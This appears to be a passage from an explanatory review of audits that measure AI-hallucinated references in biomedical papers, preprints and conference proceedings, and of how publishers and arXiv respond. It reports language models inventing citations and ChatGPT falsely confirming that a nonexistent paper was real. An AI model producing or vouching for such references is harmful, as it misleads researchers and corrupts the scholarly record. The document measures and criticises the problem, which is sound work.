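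Authors named in invented references were 22% less likely to match any real researcher. When they matched one, that researcher had on average 69% more publications and 58% more citations than authors named in comparable real references, and was somewhat more likely to have a male name. This fits the earlier finding that models memorize famous work best. But the matching method may exaggerate the difference. Zhao and colleagues linked a name to a researcher only if the citing paper was close in subject to the researcher's work, and someone with hundreds of papers is more likely to meet that condition by chance.

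The genuine references in these papers were also skewed towards prominent authors. If language models suggested many of these references, the models affect who gets cited much more than the number of invented works indicates. But inexperienced authors may tend to cite well-known papers even without using a model.

### Counting references one by one

In *Fabricated citations*, a letter to *The Lancet*, Topaz, Roguin and Gupta (2026) classified individual references. They started with about 2.5 million open-access papers published between January 2023 and February 2026, which contained 125.6 million references, and kept the 97.1 million that had a PubMed identifier (the number of a record in that database).

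A program compared each reference's title with the title in the PubMed record, flagged mismatches, and removed those caused by faulty text extraction. Claude 3.5 Haiku then removed references with loosely worded titles, such as "Depression and anxiety in young adults with ID", which probably referred to a real paper with a much longer title about people with intellectual disabilities. The program searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. A reference counted as fabricated if none of them had its title, and as having the wrong identifier if at least one did.

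This left the 4,046 fabricated references already mentioned, in 2,810 papers. (Retraction Watch's article swaps two digits and gives 4,406.) In early 2026, one paper in 277 had at least one fabricated reference. Of the affected papers, 91% had only one or two, but in a 2025 paper on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. Eleven papers in one surgical journal shared the same two authors and had 15 fabricated references in total. Topaz and colleagues consider this pattern typical of a paper mill, a business that sells manuscripts.

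The reported 12-fold increase is in hallucinated references, not in papers containing them, according to The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn*. The rate rose from about 4 references per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 51.3 in the last quarter of 2025 and 56.9 in early 2026.

According to CIDRAP, the rate of fabricated references was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers (16.7 versus 10.6 per 10,000). These figures must count affected papers, since 2,810 out of 2.5 million is about 11 per 10,000. Reviews usually cite far more works, so each reference in a review may be no more likely to be fabricated, but people who read reviews will still encounter fabricated references more often.

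Three reviewers checked 500 of the program's classifications and put its precision at 91%. Nobody measured how many fabricated references the program missed. Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews, told Retraction Watch that the letter leaves out considerable detail about its methods.

### Why the totals differ so much

Both audits cover biomedical journal articles, where their results can be compared. Topaz and colleagues checked about 39 references per paper, so their rate of 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers is about 0.013% of references. Zhao and colleagues' figure for PubMed Central, from a few months earlier, is 0.27%, about 20 times as high.

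The requirement for a PubMed identifier probably explains much of the gap. A work that doesn't exist has no identifier, so a reference to it can have one only if the author or model supplied another paper's number or a publisher's software attached the wrong one. Topaz and colleagues describe the 28.5 million references they left out as mostly websites, books and reports, but a reader commenting on Retraction Watch's article pointed out that the most blatant fabrications would be among them too. The same reader found a 2025 materials science paper with at least nine invented references, including one credited to "J. Doe" and "J. Smith".

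The definitions also differ. Topaz and colleagues classify a real paper cited under a heavily reworded title as a reference error, but it could remain unmatched in the other audit. The excess may also include references unrelated to language models.

*The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in *Nature*, gives a third estimate. The company Grounded AI ran its checking tool on just over 4,000 publications from 2025, drawn at random from five large publishers, and *Nature*'s journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They found that 65 cited at least one work that seemed not to exist, cleared 22 and could not reach a conclusion on 13. If the same rate (about 1.6%) applied to all 7 million or so scholarly publications from 2025, more than 110,000 would be affected.

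Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 86,000 to 141,000, and assuming that all publishers resemble these five adds more uncertainty. The journalists also did not check several hundred less suspicious publications, so the rate they found in the sample is a minimum.

This 1.6% is about seven times the share that Topaz and colleagues found for 2025 (1 in 458). It is much closer to the results of Zhao and colleagues, who found that the share of papers with at least one unmatched reference rose by 2 percentage points in the least affected collection and 23 in the most affected. The count of 4,046 is therefore best read as a minimum for biomedicine, and the true number is probably many times higher.

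### Conference papers

Conference proceedings are small enough for people to check every suspicious reference by hand. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) covered all 17,842 papers from three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. The researchers used a program to flag references to that field's papers or to arXiv when no database had a sufficiently similar title, then searched for the flagged works themselves. They found that 20 papers from 2024 (0.3%) and 275 from 2025 (2.6%) cited works that do not exist. At EMNLP 2025, the latest of the conferences, the share was 3.7%.

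They also found that only 123 (5%) of the 2,256 papers with a single flagged reference turned out to cite a nonexistent work, compared with 59 (77%) of the 77 papers with at least four. But two thirds of all the affected papers had only one or two flags, so checking only papers with three or more would miss most of them.

*The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo, 2026) compared the proceedings of four supercomputing conferences from 2021, before chatbots, and 2025. It found no mysterious citations in the 2021 proceedings, but 38 in 2025, spread across 13 of 353 papers. Some used a reworded title of a real paper. All four conferences required authors to disclose AI use, but no paper acknowledged using AI to generate citations. One paper that disclosed using AI only for help with grammar had a reference containing a web address with a tag that ChatGPT adds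 to its links.

In another case, the cited title existed only as an unfinished text with empty figures on ResearchGate, where anyone can post papers. Someone had uploaded it on the day of the conference's submission deadline. A check that accepts any web page as proof that a paper exists would have passed the citation.

In *Testing Our Foundations*, Denny, Barbre and colleagues (2027) examined research on computing education. From 113,588 references published since 2021, they selected 464 doubtful ones for a manual search and confirmed that 30 were hallucinated. These appeared in 14 papers, all from 2025 or 2026. At the field's main symposium, the number of hallucinated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

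Of the 30 references that Denny and colleagues found, 13 were wholly invented and 17 combined a real title with at least some false authors. Both large audits checked titles, so they would have missed the 17 hybrids. Zhao and colleagues expect such hybrids to be a minor part of the total. Denny and colleagues' search may have favoured them, because many of its candidates were real titles with mismatched authors.

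| Audit | Papers covered | Share citing a nonexistent work |
|---|---|---|
| Topaz and colleagues | Open-access biomedical papers, 2025 | 0.2% |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, all subjects, 2025 | 1.6% |
| Denny and colleagues | One computing education symposium, 2026 | 2.3% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Three language technology conferences, 2025 | 2.6% |
| Bienz and colleagues | Four supercomputing conferences, 2025 | 3.7% |

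Bienz and colleagues expect wholly invented references to disappear as models improve, because they could not get ChatGPT 5 to produce one. The figures for early 2026 don't yet show a decline, but papers appear months after they are written, so the figures would lag behind any improvement in the models.

### From preprint to journal to database

arXiv's moderators don't audit reference lists, but they do reject manuscripts for other faults. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found that by August 2025 about 2.2% of their references were hallucinated, 4.5 times the rate in accepted ones. Even so, they estimate that 78.8% of nonexistent references pass moderation. These two figures fit together if rejected manuscripts contain only about 6% of all references. Moderators catch some invented references by rejecting weak papers, but they reject too few papers to catch most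 of them.

Journals remove few of the hallucinated references in the preprints they publish. Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that contained unmatched references through to publication and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated references remained in the published versions. This figure covers only preprints that a journal accepted, so it doesn't show how many hallucinated references journals kept out by rejecting manuscripts.

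That number may be large. Joe Shockman, who runs Grounded AI, told Naddaf and Quill that his company's tool flags about ten times as many problematic citations in submissions as in publications. He sells the tool, and the publishers that tested it may have chosen journals with known problems. But his observation is compatible with the 85.3%, because a journal can reject many bad manuscripts and still not check the references in those it accepts.

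More prestigious journals offer limited protection. Rates were clearly lower in the top tenth of biomedical journals ranked by impact and clearly higher in the bottom tenth. Among the journals in between, rates ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no consistent trend.

After a paper is published, Google Scholar can list its invented references as citation-only entries, as it did with the phantom Williamson paper. Zhao and colleagues found that references to such entries, which match no real publication, have increased steeply since 2024 in all four collections. In a statement quoted by HealthDay, Topaz said that other papers already cite some of the fabricated references, but did not say how many.

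### Whether future models will learn them

Zhao and colleagues argue that future models will learn today's invented references, because developers often train models on the open-access papers that contain them. They cite research on models trained on other models' output but didn't test the claim for references.

Models seem unlikely to recall most individual invented references, because they begin to recall a paper's details only at about 90 citations, and most invented works probably have far fewer. An invented work that is widely cited could be an exception.

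False citations can reach a model's answers more directly through search than through training. ChatGPT, for example, wrongly confirmed that a nonexistent Williamson paper was real, based on a web page. Removing false entries from databases would therefore help even if no model memorises them.

### What journals and conferences do

Publishers have mostly responded by screening submissions, and their penalties vary widely. Most of the practices in this table come from statements to Naddaf and Quill in early 2026.

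| Publisher or venue | Practice |
|---|---|
| Taylor & Francis | Returns papers with doubtful references to the authors, and usually rejects those with more than a small share |
| Sage | May reject the paper, or ask for a revision if the conclusions don't depend on the reference |
| Wiley | May ask the authors to clarify minor issues |
| Springer Nature | Withdraws submissions found to contain hallucinated references |
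| Frontiers | Screens submissions with its own AI tool, which flags about 5% for possible reference problems |
| IOP Publishing | Screens submissions to all the journals it owns with Grounded AI's tool |
| *Review of International Political Economy* | Rejects the paper and bars the authors from resubmitting it |
| ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference | Rejected every paper confirmed to have a hallucinated reference |

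Alison Johnston, co-lead editor of the *Review of International Political Economy*, rejected about a quarter of some 100 submissions in January 2026 because of fake references. Few audits of published papers have reported a rate near that. This suggests that fake references are much more common in submissions than in published papers, though one journal in one month is weak evidence.

ICLR's screening gives an idea of how much work a citation audit takes. The company GPTZero checked more than 700,000 citations and flagged 9,000 (about 1.3%), in around 1,000 manuscripts, for human review. The organisers would not say how many papers they rejected.

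The metadata that screening programs rely on can also be wrong. Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors didn't match the database of the ACM, a large computing society. The most common cause, found in 229 cases, was that the ACM's database had garbled a reference that was correct in the printed paper. An editor should therefore check the PDF before writing to the authors.

Correction after publication is rarer. When Topaz and colleagues did their audit in February 2026, publishers had not responded to 98.4% of the affected papers. Many publishers presumably didn't know about the references, so this is stronger evidence that nobody was checking than that publishers refuse to act. The letter recommends that publishers also screen older papers and that databases attach warnings to affected ones. Topaz told Retraction Watch that improvements in AI won't remove the references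 already in print.

### arXiv's suspensions and limits

In May 2026, Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit work with "incontrovertible evidence" that they didn't check a language model's output. 404 Media quotes his examples, which include hallucinated references and leftover remarks by the model, such as an offer to revise a summary. After the ban, a peer-reviewed venue must accept an author's papers before arXiv will take them.

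arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, explained the details to CERN Courier (2026). A detection program identifies suspect papers, and readers can report ones that it missed. arXiv generally holds all co-authors responsible, unless someone listed them without their consent. For a collaboration with thousands of members, it leaves the main penalty to the collaboration. Suspended authors can apply for reinstatement, and any remaining restrictions typically end after three peer-reviewed papers. Sigurðsson considers this stricter enforcement of existing standards, not a new rule.

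Research integrity specialists disagree about how well arXiv's enforcement mechanism will work. Anna Abalkina of the Free University of Berlin told Times Higher Education that she welcomes a real means of enforcement, which she sees as aimed mainly at paper mills. Reese Richardson of Northwestern University doubts that arXiv can apply it at scale. Thousands of manuscripts a year may qualify for punishment, and staff would have to judge each case and answer appeals. If arXiv pursues only a few, the risk may be too low to deter anyone.

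Neither view has been tested, and CERN Courier does not report the number of suspensions. Zhao and colleagues' data end in August 2025, before the policy, but the same method could measure the policy's effect. If the ban deters authors, the excess of unmatched references on arXiv should fall compared with SSRN or bioRxiv.

In October 2026, arXiv also limited each author to two new submissions a month and three under consideration at a time. Gault (2026) reports that monthly submissions had risen from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026, and that volunteer moderators couldn't keep up. The total still rose to 42,000 in October, according to *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (Times Higher Education, 2026), though it might have risen further without the limit, which affects only the most prolific authors. But the limit won't stop an author who submits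 one paper with an invented reference, and most affected papers have only one or two such references.

### Is a fabricated reference misconduct?

In March 2026, David Resnik, a bioethicist at the US National Institutes of Health, and Mohammad Hosseini, a research ethics scholar at Northwestern University, argued that an AI-generated reference to a nonexistent work may be misconduct under US federal rules. This applies if the reference serves as data and the researcher showed indifference to the risk by not checking it. In a review article, for example, the cited studies are the evidence for the conclusions, so inventing a study amounts to inventing data. A false reference in the background section of a laboratory paper would not meet this test.

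In a commentary on the *Lancet* letter, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, both former editors of *JAMA* journals, argue that authors are responsible for everything in their paper and that journals should retract any paper with a fabricated reference. They say retractions might make other authors check more carefully. David Sanders, a biologist at Purdue University, also favours retractions, along with publishing bans. In Times Higher Education's *Do we need harsher sanctions for research misconduct?*, he asks how anyone can trust authors' data if those authors don't check their references.

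Others think this goes too far. Topaz told Retraction Watch that many of the papers with one or two fabricated references probably contain honest mistakes, and that a correction may be more proportionate when the references are incidental. Renee Hoch, head of publication ethics at PLOS, noted that misconduct requires intent, which institutions, not journals, have to establish. Sakai and colleagues add that an author may have copied a fabricated reference from Google Scholar or a reference manager, so its presence alone shouldn't lead to a penalty.

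Much of the disagreement is about what a false reference shows about the rest of the paper. Dietterich argues that it makes the whole paper untrustworthy. The high rate of invented references in manuscripts that arXiv rejected supports him to some extent, since it suggests that they often accompany other faults. But that rate is an average, so it can't establish that any particular paper is unsound. The evidence justifies a closer look at every affected paper, but retraction only when the conclusions depend on the nonexistent works.

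Hosseini told Naddaf and Quill that a journal must at least publish a correction for a faulty reference, even if the reference doesn't affect the findings and the authors disclosed their use of AI.

### The commoner errors

Hosseini also called the *Lancet* audit "simplistic" and its subject low-hanging fruit, because he considers inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated citations a bigger problem than citations to nonexistent works. Zhao and colleagues agree that real works cited for claims they don't support are more common and harder to detect than fabricated ones.

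Serious misquotations are far more common than invented references. In medical journals, about 8% of quotations have major errors, while Zhao and colleagues put the rate of hallucinated references in PubMed Central at 0.27%. Among 1,000 citations, that is about 80 serious misquotations and 3 invented works. Even SSRN, which has the highest rate of invented works, would have only 19.

Tay tested 100 references from specialised academic search tools and reports that the tools almost never cite a work that doesn't exist, because they retrieve real papers and use ordinary code to verify each citation. They can still cite a real paper for a claim it doesn't support.

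Checking that references exist is still worthwhile because it takes little effort and can draw attention to careless papers. But correcting a reference doesn't establish that it supports the claim. In January 2026, the computer scientist Guillaume Cabanac reported that a paper in the *International Dental Journal* cited a garbled version of one of his preprints. A co-author told Naddaf and Quill that the team had independently verified all the references ChatGPT suggested, and that this one had slipped in during drafting. In March, the journal corrected the reference to the real preprint, which is about detecting fabricated papers. The dental paper is about estimating the carbon emissions of dental practices, so a reader would still have to open the preprint to check whether it supports the sentence that cites it.
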